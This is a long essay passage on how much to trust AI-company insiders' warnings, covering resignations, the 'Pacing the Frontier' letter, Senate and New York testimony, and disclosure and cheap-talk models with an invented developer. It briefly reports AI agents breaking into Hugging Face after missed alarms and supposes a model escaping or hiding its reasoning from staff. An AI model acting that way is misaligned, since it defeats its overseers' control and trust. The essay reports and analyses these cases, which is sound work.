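|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | A senior post, at the age of 75 | Nothing about Google, but he now expected human-level AI much sooner than before | Google's internal work, because his warning was about the whole field |
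| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | The leadership of a safety team | His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power | The amounts and who refused them, probably because of confidentiality |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | The leadership of a safety team | None | The events behind his complaint, for reasons he did not give |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | A research job | Little, since OpenAI had already announced the advertising she objected to | Any internal evidence that ChatGPT could manipulate users, if she had seen some |
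| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, June 2026 | His salary, with no new job | How managers handled his proposed limits on military use | The wording of the military contract, which he may not have seen |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | All his Anthropic shares, two months before any vested | What he had heard colleagues and executives say in private | Names, projects and test results, because he did not intend to reveal secrets |

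Coxon's case is closest to that of the Larkfield engineer. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". An insincere person would have waited to give the same warning until November, when Coxon would have had his first shares and the company was selling stock to the public.

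Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which may have made the loss easier to bear. The shares are unlikely to have motivated his warning, though, because he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". If his words affected the value of OpenAI's shares at all, they probably lowered it.

*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Coxon's post drew over 150 million views within two days. He could hardly have counted on this, since Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about one million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg thinks Coxon benefited from good timing, because the public had recently turned against the data centres that AI companies were building. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible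 because people keep hearing it. This can happen with both true and false claims, so view counts don't show which of the three men was right.

Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, gave up less money, since he was at an age when most people have retired. He said he left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted responsibly. His change of mind is probably more informative than his resignation. He had believed that general AI was decades away, and a scientist who publicly abandons his own view risks some of his reputation.

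Leike soon took a similar job at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, so he probably lost little by resigning. But he disclosed something that OpenAI could have refuted from its own records. The company had publicly promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, and he wrote that the team sometimes struggled to get enough. Sharma's letter of resignation from Anthropic made no comparable claim for the company to answer. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the letter warned "the world is in peril" and described how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". The letter did not explain what had happened. Hitzig's warning was about advertising, so it is not evidence that she feared a catastrophe.

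Turner provided the most detail in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, which describes a 25-page proposal for contract terms that would have restricted military use of Google's AI. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, and they never replied. At 11:45 one night, he learned from a Signal group that Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon. Google never announced the deal internally. These facts embarrass Google but would not help a competitor build anything.

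Some of Turner's other claims are guesses. He thinks Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, never threatened to resign over the deal, because a threat from someone so important would have produced at least some binding limits. The lack of such limits is weak evidence, since Google might have refused Dean too. Turner calls this claim a guess, which helps the reader separate it from what he saw.

Dean and Hassabis both signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that a pledge has to bind people even when they lose something by keeping it, and that those who signed should explain themselves or leave. But staying does not prove that someone is insincere. An engineer may stay because she likes the salary or because she believes a worse person would replace her, and outsiders who know only that she still has the job cannot tell which.

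### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", was a collective warning from people who mostly kept their jobs. Lichtenberg reports that more than 1,100 people signed it at the launch, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The total later reached 1,386. The *Right to Warn* letter of 2024 had 13 signatories.

The employers' attitudes probably explain much of the difference. The 2026 letter asked the government for help rather than asking the companies for concessions, and an Anthropic employee who saw the founders' names on it had little to fear from adding her own. She might even have worried more about leaving it off. Once an employer's leaders endorse a letter, signing it carries almost no risk for employees, so an ambitious employee who does not care about the subject can sign as easily as one who is frightened by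 it.

For the same reason, signatures from companies whose leaders did not sign would be better evidence of concern than signatures from Anthropic. The founders' signatures are harder to interpret. They had the power to slow down at least one company, but they may sincerely have feared that rivals would overtake it.

The 1,386 signatories were not independent witnesses either, because many work in the same few buildings and have seen the same test results. People who signed after the launch also knew that more than a thousand others already had. Lichtenberg describes research on information cascades, in which people stop relying on their own judgment once enough others have visibly taken a side. The last few hundred signatures may therefore add little to the first few hundred.

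Jasmine Wang estimated that 8% to 10% of frontier developers' staff signed the letter, which would mean about nine in ten did not. Some of them presumably disagreed, while others may have missed the letter, disliked its proposal or thought it too mild. The letter is decent evidence that worry about the pace of development was common and respectable inside the companies by July 2026, but it contained no new facts about any model.

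### Testimony in Washington

Unlike an open letter, testimony to a legislature can carry a penalty for lying and give legislators a chance to ask questions. On 17 September 2024, a Senate subcommittee heard from four people who had worked at or overseen AI and technology companies, including former OpenAI director Helen Toner and former OpenAI researcher William Saunders. Senator Richard Blumenthal put all four under oath, according to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*.

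The most important new fact came from Saunders (2024), who said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that for long periods at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI's records could confirm or refute this claim about the past, and he would have risked prosecution by inventing it. Reuters' November 2026 account of staff who had worried about OpenAI's security for years supports him in general, though not on these particular weaknesses. His testimony also shows that a witness can describe a security failure clearly without explaining how to exploit it.

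Toner's testimony was more guarded. She wrote in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, adding that he knew and respected the limits on what she could discuss. She answered with two incidents that the press had already covered. She said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that OpenAI had launched GPT-4o a day before a Google event that might have upstaged it.

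The Indian launch resembles what Daniel Kokotajlo described in a complaint that Microsoft had denied a few months earlier. Toner was a director of OpenAI at the time of the launch. She presented the story as publicly reported, but she would have had good reason to leave it out if she had learned on the board that it was false. Her testimony therefore makes the story somewhat more believable, even though the story was not new.

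Senator Josh Hawley then asked about Sam Altman's dealings with the board. Toner said she would elaborate as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations", and returned to the same safety board. Hawley also read out Altman's assurance to the Senate that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before any release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said the company's activities could be accurately described that way, but that the real question was how much testing was enough and who decided. By her account, Altman's assurance might have been true and still left out what mattered most.

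Toner's oath to tell the senators the whole truth did not free her from her duty to keep part of it secret for OpenAI, and the senators chose not to press her. The subcommittee could have forced an answer with a subpoena, but only if it had wanted a confrontation. The public got a well-placed witness's opinion, illustrated with facts that newspapers had already published.

Oaths also do little to make forecasts more reliable. Toner testified that many people at the leading companies expected AI as capable as a human within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She could be prosecuted for lying about what they had told her, but neither she nor they could be prosecuted if the forecasts turned out to be wrong.

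### Testimony in New York

The New York City Council held a larger hearing on 5 October 2026, less than a month after Coxon resigned. Coxon testified in person, and Turner and Kokotajlo testified by video. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* quotes Coxon as saying, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet." He also told the council that, on the current path, humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, which could end in extinction. Turner warned that AI with goals of its own might one day be more dangerous to America than China. They mainly gave judgments and forecasts, most of which they or others had already published.

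Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send witnesses only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. Musk's SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena. The company witnesses testified under oath, but CNBC did not report whether the former employees did.

Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each of the four companies to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe, and none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied, "I don't know", and said it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". She was also frustrated by indirect answers about who would be legally liable if a model caused deaths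 or serious financial harm.

Dwyer was right that if even the lowest figure is intolerable, a company should act the same way whichever figure is correct. Toner had told the Senate in her written testimony that there was no agreed scientific method for assessing these risks, so an honest witness might well refuse to give a number on an employer's behalf. But Logan Graham, who testified for Anthropic, could have mentioned the estimates that his chief executive and the company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, had already given in public. The council learned less about Anthropic's beliefs from sworn testimony than it could have from interviews and social media. Lawyers had more reason to worry about the testimony, because a plaintiff could quote it.

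Dwyer did say in her answer that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. This gives legislators a standard, stated under oath, for judging OpenAI's later decisions, though they would still need to see the case OpenAI makes for each model.

The council was also considering a law that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay. Such a reward would probably bring out more facts, as it seems to in American health-care fraud cases. It would also make a whistleblower's sincerity harder to judge, because she could profit from speaking out. The reward would still be worthwhile if investigators could check her claims, since her motives would matter much less.

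### Grudges, rivals and friends

People who resign may be angry with their former employer. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point". A bitter person may exaggerate, but Leike's quarrel was about the same problem he was warning of. If a company does deprive its safety team of resources, the head of that team will be one of the angriest people there, so his anger alone is poor evidence that he is wrong.

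Coxon shows few signs of a grudge. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he feared that a race would eventually force it to cut corners. *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, in Dalmacija Danas, translates the thread he posted on leaving. In it he credited Anthropic with understanding the stakes better than OpenAI and blamed its behaviour on the race. He was also optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down.

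Some people leave for a competitor and then criticise their old company, as Leike did. They may sincerely believe the new employer is safer, but they may also want a good welcome there. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May but left the industry in September, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he first raised his concerns with his managers and considered a safety job at the company, but felt that even this would make him "complicit in the race".

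Some supporters of faster development instead accuse Coxon of resigning as part of a coordinated plot, promoted by people linked to the effective altruism movement, to win regulations that favour the largest companies. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a *Wall Street Journal* profile, gives his reply that he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and safety advocates for advice. Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group and wants AI development to slow down, was among those he met before quitting. Such friends helped spread the message, which partly explains why so many people heard it, but not why a man with no public profile would give up his shares for a regulation that would benefit companies he no longer worked for.

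### The trouble with vague warnings

Forlini complained that Coxon offered no proof, no emails and no examples of leaders ignoring a danger. She quotes Ian Krietzberg, a reporter at Puck News, as saying that Coxon revealed no non-public information and was not blowing the whistle on either company. Coxon's warning is hard to refute because it sets no deadline. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that he wrote there would "soon" be superhuman systems able to "hack anything".

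Confidentiality agreements explain only some of the vagueness. Turner gave dates, names and an account of what happened to a document while apparently keeping Google's technical secrets. Coxon could perhaps have described in similar detail how Anthropic responded to his concerns. He rejects the label of whistleblower and says he was only repeating in public what AI researchers discuss in private. He had seen no safety compromise at Anthropic, so he may also have had no scandal there to reveal. Readers who assume that his NDA conceals something terrible are guessing based on their own fears.

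One part of Coxon's warning was specific enough to test, because it concerned what his colleagues believed. Within a day Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right, and two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported his account. Benton, who had left for METR in late August, called it "broadly accurate". Outsiders could learn that these fears were real without anyone publishing a secret. According to NDTV, Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about future systems that improve themselves. Many of the frightened people who shared Coxon's post probably missed that distinction.

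Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was in a position to hear such conversations, and Anthropic's restrained language to investors fits his account. But he named nobody, so no executive can confirm or deny it. Some executives have also been blunt in public. Toner's testimony quotes Altman describing the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". If executives do understate their fears, they probably do so by choosing when and how often to mention extinction, since they clearly don't avoid the subject.

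### How insiders' predictions have fared

A forecaster's record is one of the few ways to judge predictions that rest on secret evidence. Insiders' records are mixed. In 2016, while working at Google, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. He was right that AI would become good at reading scans, but he misjudged how much else the job involved and how slowly hospitals would change.

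Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fifteen months later Anthropic, which sells a leading coding model and uses it heavily, said Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. Amodei was right about the direction, unlike many who doubted him, but wrong about the date. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a worse error from 2023, when a former OpenAI engineer was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. The story is second-hand and the engineer is unnamed, so it deserves little weight.

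Kokotajlo has a better record. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario that correctly anticipated the popularity of chatbots and American limits on chip sales to China, among other things. He wrote it before he joined OpenAI, so its success shows that he is a good forecaster, but not that working inside a company makes people better at forecasting.

Anyone can check a smaller claim in Saunders's sworn testimony against OpenAI's own announcement. He told the Senate that OpenAI's new o1 system had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. According to the announcement, published five days earlier, the system scored around the middle of the field under the contest's normal rules and passed the gold-medal mark only when OpenAI let it submit 10,000 answers per problem. Saunders may not have meant to mislead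 anyone, but leaving out that condition made the result sound better than it was. An OpenAI system did reach the gold-medal mark under normal limits in August 2025, so he was right about the direction of progress.

Leike's May 2024 warning has held up fairly well. He wrote that OpenAI was not on course to get security, monitoring and several other problems right. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after staff had missed or misread a series of alarms. His list was long enough that something on it was likely to go wrong, but monitoring and security were among the first items he named.

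These examples are few and unrepresentative, because people remember striking successes and embarrassing failures and forget the rest. Still, they suggest that insiders are better at predicting what AI will be able to do than when it will do it or how the world will respond. A warning of extinction within a decade depends on all three predictions.

Two more predictions can soon be checked. Saunders said in September 2024 that it was "plausible" someone could build artificial general intelligence in as little as three years. OpenAI told journalists in September 2026 that its newest model already qualified, according to the Greek site Reporter's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). But the company profits from that claim, and experts disagree about what the term means. Saunders had also only called the timeline "plausible", so he would not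 have been wrong if no one had met it. Coxon was bolder, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that some of the most aggressive scenarios were on track, but he too hedged, saying that things "could" already be out of control by the end of 2027.

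## How much should a listener infer from a warning that leaves out the evidence?

When Helen Toner told senators that she would answer as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed, they could not tell whether she was keeping something alarming secret or had little to add. Economists have studied similar situations since the early 1980s, usually with a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. Their models help to work out when a vague answer or a silence is evidence of bad news, though they cannot show what Toner knew.

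*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) sorts most economic research on strategic communication into two groups. Some economists assume that speakers can say anything and that listeners cannot check it. Others assume that listeners can check every statement, so speakers may keep quiet but cannot lie. Insiders' warnings mix claims that can be checked with claims that cannot. A company's records could refute an invented test result, but no record could refute an engineer who says that her company is "not ready" for its next model.

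### Claims that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied cheap talk between a sender who knows a number and a receiver who does not. The receiver hears the sender's message and then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that if the two want different actions, and each correctly anticipates how the other will behave, the sender reports only a range that contains the number.

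Suppose the danger of a new model at Larkfield, the invented developer, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and an engineer there knows the value. Listeners want their level of concern to match the danger. The engineer wants it to be 10 points higher, perhaps because she thinks the public is too relaxed in general. If listeners believed exact figures from her, she would add 10 to the true one, so they should not believe them.

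A speaker who cannot share her evidence, and who wants listeners to rate a danger 10 points higher than it is on a scale from 0 to 100, can still credibly say whether it is above or below 30. If listeners start out thinking every level is equally likely, they will estimate 15 when she says "below 30" and 65 when she says "above 30". When the true figure is 30, she wants them to estimate 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so either message suits her equally well. At any higher figure she prefers "above 30" and at any lower figure "below 30", so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted only 5 extra points, she could credibly distinguish three ranges. If she wanted 25 or more, listeners should ignore her.

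A vague warning is poor evidence that the speaker is withholding details because of a contract, because an engineer who had signed nothing, but whose claims nobody could check, might also have to be vague to be believed.

The calculation also shows why listeners need to know what the speaker wants. A Larkfield spokesman who wanted concern to be 10 points lower than the danger could credibly say only whether the danger was above or below 70. If he said "above 70", listeners should estimate the danger at 85, compared with 65 after the engineer's strongest warning. This agrees with the common-sense view that an admission counts for more when it hurts the person making it. But if the critics are right that chief executives profit from alarm, the executives' warnings deserve the same discount as the engineer's.

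Crawford and Sobel's model suits forecasts and general judgments, such as Jacob Coxon's claim that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI. It suits warnings made under an NDA less well, because the sender in the model chooses how vague to be, while a speaker under an NDA has to omit details that listeners might have believed and checked. The model also leaves out resignations, which require the speaker to give something up.

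Most insiders who lie risk their reputation or, under oath, prison. In Kartik's model, where the penalty for a lie grows with its size, speakers exaggerate and listeners discount what they hear. When listeners expect exaggeration, an engineer who describes a danger in measured terms may sound as though she has seen very little.

### Why silence should reveal bad news

Silence is much easier to interpret when speakers can prove what they know. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller who knows how many apples are in each of his boxes, which hold up to 100. He can say as much or as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because buyers will count the apples later.

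If a seller says that a box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. Grossman (1981) showed that a seller who expects buyers to reason this way will announce the exact number, even without competitors. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) similarly concludes that buyers should expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

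Suppose there are 11 standard safety tests, and Larkfield publishes its model's results on nine of them. By Grossman's reasoning, readers should assume that the model failed the other two, because Larkfield would have published two more passes. The conclusion follows only if readers know that Larkfield ran all 11 tests, Larkfield could publish a pass without expense or penalty, and someone would catch a false result.

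The same reasoning does not apply to Larkfield's engineer, because she could face penalties under her NDA for disclosing evidence. Larkfield can publish its own results or release her from the agreement, so Grossman's argument gives listeners more reason to be suspicious of the company's silence than of hers. If she offers to describe one test result that contains no trade secret, and Larkfield refuses permission, the company has chosen to withhold it. The refusal is still not proof of bad news, because a company that released one former employee would face similar requests from others, and would sometimes have good reason to say no.

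Grossman also considered qualities that a seller cannot easily describe or prove. Most buyers cannot judge how well a car was built, but they can see whether it breaks down. A confident seller can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than a full warranty. An AI company could make a comparable promise by accepting liability for any harm its models cause. The companies' witnesses were reluctant to discuss such liability at the New York hearing.

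However, a developer's refusal to accept full liability is weaker evidence about its model than a missing warranty is about a car. Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, but harm from an AI model also depends on who uses it. A company with an excellent model might reasonably refuse to pay for whatever criminals do with it. No company could pay for the worst catastrophes, so a promise to do so would be worth little.

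### When disclosure is costly or listeners are unsure what the speaker knows

Verrecchia's *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) reviews his 1983 model of a manager for whom disclosing information is costly, for instance because competitors can use it. The manager discloses only news good enough to be worth the cost. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether his news is terrible or mediocre, so they should not assume the worst.

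An engineer who wants to warn the public makes the same decision in reverse, since she wants to disclose alarming news. Suppose she can now prove where the danger lies on the scale from 0 to 100, and wants listeners to be as worried as possible. Breaking her NDA would be as bad for her as losing 10 points of public concern. She will speak only if the danger is above 20, so listeners who hear nothing should estimate it at 10, the middle of the remaining range. At exactly 20 she would gain nothing by speaking, because 20 points of concern minus 10 for breaking the NDA leaves the same 10 that she gets from silence.

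If an employee would lose 40 points by breaking her NDA, she will speak only when the danger is above 80 out of 100, and her silence implies an average danger of 40. If she would lose 50 points or more, she never speaks, and her silence leaves listeners' estimate at 50, where it started. The more money a company can threaten to take from its staff, the less their silence should reassure listeners.

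In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the manager reveals, but the penalty for breaking an NDA may depend on what the engineer reveals. Larkfield might hesitate to sue her over evidence of a deadly danger, because the lawsuit would publicise it. The worst news would then be the least risky to disclose, and her silence would be more reassuring than the calculation suggests. But a company also has the most reason to punish the most damaging revelation, and outsiders do not know which motive is usually stronger.

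In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when disclosing it would not change their companies' future earnings. One of his answers was that investors do not know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager who withholds a bad one can appear to have none.

Suppose a test gives each model a safety score from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and outsiders think there is an even chance that Larkfield has run the test. If Larkfield wants to look as safe as possible, it will publish any score above about 41 and hide the rest, and outsiders should treat its silence as a score of about 41. They can't assume zero, as Grossman's apple buyers would, because Larkfield may have no score to publish. If they were 90% sure it had run the test, they should treat its silence as a score of about 24.

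A company benefits when outsiders do not know which tests it has run. A rule that made developers list the tests they had run, even without the results, would put pressure on them to publish the results too. But a company might then skip a test it expected to fail.

Dye's reasoning also applies to former employees, because secret exit agreements leave listeners unsure whether someone who stays silent has anything to report. But unlike the managers in Dye's model, who cannot prove that they have no news, a former employee can often give some reassurance if a journalist asks. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. An NDA may cover such a remark, but a company has little reason to punish someone for it.

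An insider can therefore answer "no" to that question fairly safely, while answering "yes" might bring a lawsuit. A refusal to answer is a worse sign than silence from someone who hasn't been asked, unless the person refuses all such questions on principle.

### Do people read silence sceptically enough?

Grossman's argument also requires listeners to be suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender received a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the truth, while senders earned more the higher the guess was.

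If everyone reasoned like Grossman's buyers, senders with any number from 2 to 5 would reveal it, and receivers would treat silence as a 1. In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seem to have understood this, since their stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. For example, a sender with a 2 gains by staying quiet if receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.5.

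In the game, disclosure was free and receivers knew that the sender had a number, so it resembles a company deciding whether to publish a test result more than an engineer deciding whether to break an NDA. It therefore suggests that the public judges silent companies too favorably. Feedback helped the players, but outsiders seldom learn what a company has withheld, and when they do, it may be months later, as with OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal.

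People who already distrust AI companies may make the opposite mistake and treat every silence as proof of a scandal. The experiment is poor evidence about such people, because its players had no history with each other and no strong feelings about the secret number.

### One warning, with and without a contract

A listener estimating the chance of a hidden problem at a real company would have to guess how often insiders speak when there is a problem and how often they speak when there is none. The numbers in this example are invented, but the method works with any others.

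Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 companies like Larkfield have a serious hidden problem. A listener who has heard nothing else should put the probability of a problem at any one company at 20%. Each company has one insider who might speak. If there is a problem and no contract, she gives a specific warning 50% of the time, a vague one 20% of the time and none 30% of the time. If there is no problem, she still gives a specific warning 2% of the time and a vague one 10% of the time, because a few people misread a test or exaggerate, and she gives none the other 88% of the time.

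Now suppose every insider signs a contract that stops 80% of the specific warnings. Half of the people it stops give a vague warning instead, and the other half say nothing.

| What the listener hears | No contract: companies with a problem | No contract: companies without | Probability of a problem | Contract: companies with a problem | Contract: companies without | Probability of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
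| A specific warning | 1,000 | 160 | 86% | 200 | 32 | 86% |
| A vague warning | 400 | 800 | 33% | 800 | 864 | 48% |
| Nothing | 600 | 7,040 | 8% | 1,000 | 7,104 | 12% |

The contract makes a vague warning more alarming because it adds 400 vague warnings from companies with a problem and only 64 from companies without one. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence by dividing the probability that a company with a problem gives a vague warning by the probability that a company without one does. The contract raises this ratio from 2 to about 3.7.

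The contract also makes silence slightly less reassuring. A listener who hears nothing should still think a problem is unlikely, and even after a vague warning, the chance of one is slightly below half. These probabilities are far too low to justify assuming a disaster when someone says "I signed an NDA."

The contract does the most harm by reducing how many problems come to light. Insiders give specific warnings about 1,000 of the 2,000 hidden problems without the contract, but under it they give specific warnings about only 200 and say nothing about another 1,000.

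An NDA is not in itself a sign of trouble if every company uses one. It leaves listeners less certain, but their estimate of the chance of trouble, averaged over everything they might hear, is 20% with or without the NDA.

### What would change the answer

The result depends on how often insiders give vague warnings when there is no problem. Suppose some of them say "I cannot tell you" even then, so that the rate is 40%, the same as the rate under the contract when there is a problem. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a vague warning leaves the probability of a problem at 20%. Silence lowers it only slightly, to about 17%.

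People can have innocent reasons for saying "I cannot tell you". A careful lawyer may advise a client to give that answer to every question about her old job, so that nobody can learn anything from which questions she refuses. Others may say it because they enjoy sounding important or have a book to sell. Before treating the phrase as a hint of undisclosed evidence, a listener should ask whether the speaker would have said it even if she had seen nothing.

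The effect also depends on what people do when a contract stops them from giving a specific warning. If they all said nothing, instead of half of them giving a vague warning, a vague warning would imply 33%, the same as without a contract, and silence would imply about 16%. A non-disparagement clause would probably have an effect more like this, because it forbids vague criticism too.

Listeners may not know whether a contract exists. If they think one is as likely to exist as not, a vague warning should bring their estimate to about 42%, and silence should bring it to about 10%. A company that keeps its exit agreements secret therefore leads listeners to give too little weight to vague warnings from people who have signed one and too much to vague warnings from people who have signed nothing.

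Two people who hear the same warning can reasonably disagree. Under the contract, a listener who started at 2% should move to about 7% after a vague warning, while one who started at 50% should move to about 79%. This may explain part of the argument over Coxon's post, which critics found empty but many worried readers found convincing.

The direction of the percentages matters more than their exact values. A confidentiality contract makes a vague warning stronger evidence if some people who would have given specific warnings give vague ones instead, and if specific warnings are better evidence than the vague warnings people would give without a contract. Both conditions are plausible for AI companies. The study of Glassdoor reviews supports the idea that NDAs mostly suppress bad news, but nobody has measured how many specific warnings NDAs stop at a frontier developer.

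### A hundred signatures from one source

When many insiders sign the same letter, a listener shouldn't repeat the calculation for each name unless their warnings are independent. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the probability of a problem from 20% to more than 99%. But suppose that one tester at Larkfield thinks she saw a model escape, and nine colleagues sign with her because they take her word for it. If they would have believed her just as readily had she misread the log, their signatures add no evidence, and the probability should rise only to 33%, whether nine colleagues sign or 99.

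The philosopher Alvin Goldman proved this point using the rules of probability. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered two people, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis, H. Y's agreement adds to the evidence only if this condition holds:

P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is false)

Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X if Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement then adds no evidence for X's claim, even if Y is not a blind follower and agrees with X only 40% of the time.

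A second signer's agreement adds evidence if she might have avoided the first signer's mistake, either by seeing different evidence or by examining the first signer's reasons critically before accepting them. Suppose another Larkfield engineer reads the tester's log, and would sign the letter 60% of the time if the tester was right but only 30% of the time if the tester was wrong. The engineer's signature then raises the probability that the tester was right from 33% to 50%.

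*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to be cautious about the principle is that people choose whom to trust. If nine engineers who know the tester's past work all believe her, that is some evidence that she is usually right, even if none of them has read the log. Their signatures therefore deserve some weight, but not as much as if each signer had seen the model escape.

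People can be independent witnesses to one claim but not to another. Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton supported Coxon's account of what AI researchers say in private, and each could draw on his own conversations. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about what researchers believe. It is much weaker evidence that AI will escape human control, because they have worked at the same company and read many of the same arguments.

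Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether people who sign a warning have seen the evidence or only heard about it. An employee may know about another team's model only from a colleague, and an NDA may stop both of them from explaining who saw what. A letter could help by stating how many signatories had examined the evidence themselves. That number would reveal almost nothing useful to a competitor.

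More potential witnesses do not always produce more information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when people are harmed by disclosing checkable information, adding another person who could disclose it can sometimes leave the listener worse off, because each has less reason to come forward if someone else may do so. If 12 engineers at Larkfield see the same failed test, all of them may wait for a colleague to break the NDA.

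### Goldman's tests under secrecy

Goldman mainly asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their qualifications and reputation among people able to judge them, their interests and biases, and their past record. Some of these tests still work fairly well when the experts have to keep secrets, but others hardly work.

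Secrecy does the most damage to the test of arguments. Laypeople often cannot judge technical evidence, and an NDA also keeps it from the other experts who could examine it for them in an ordinary scientific dispute. Goldman suggests that a layperson can still notice which side answers the other's points, since an expert who repeatedly fails to reply may know less. But a missing answer should count against a speaker only if she was free to give one, and an insider's contract may forbid it. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed each left accusations unanswered, and each could cite confidentiality. A quick, confident reply is also weak evidence because, as Goldman warns, good coaching can produce it.

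Agreement among experts is still useful if they reached their views separately. Outside scientists can independently judge whether AI is likely to become dangerous, but not whether an unreleased model has hidden its reasoning from Larkfield's staff. For that, a listener needs insiders who examined different evidence.

A speaker's qualifications are easier to check than evidence she has withheld. Goldman compares experts with eyewitnesses to a crime, whom a juror can assess by finding out whether they were at the scene and how well they can see. A journalist can confirm that an engineer worked on the model she describes and had access to its logs, without learning what the logs contained. These checks show that she could know what she claims, but they don't help much with forecasts, and readers can't do them themselves when the source is anonymous.

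Secrecy interferes least with checking a speaker's interests, because salaries, share sales and new jobs often become public. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap suggests caution when a developer publishes favourable tests of its own model, though it does not prove that the companies' researchers were biased, since the companies may have paid for studies only of their most promising drugs.

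In AI, however, different interests push speakers in different directions, and listeners may not know which matters most to a given speaker. The test becomes unreliable when a former employee does not disclose her shares or a secret exit agreement. Goldman also warns that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding. AI safety researchers depend on others believing that AI is dangerous, so a listener cannot remove this possible bias by consulting more of them.

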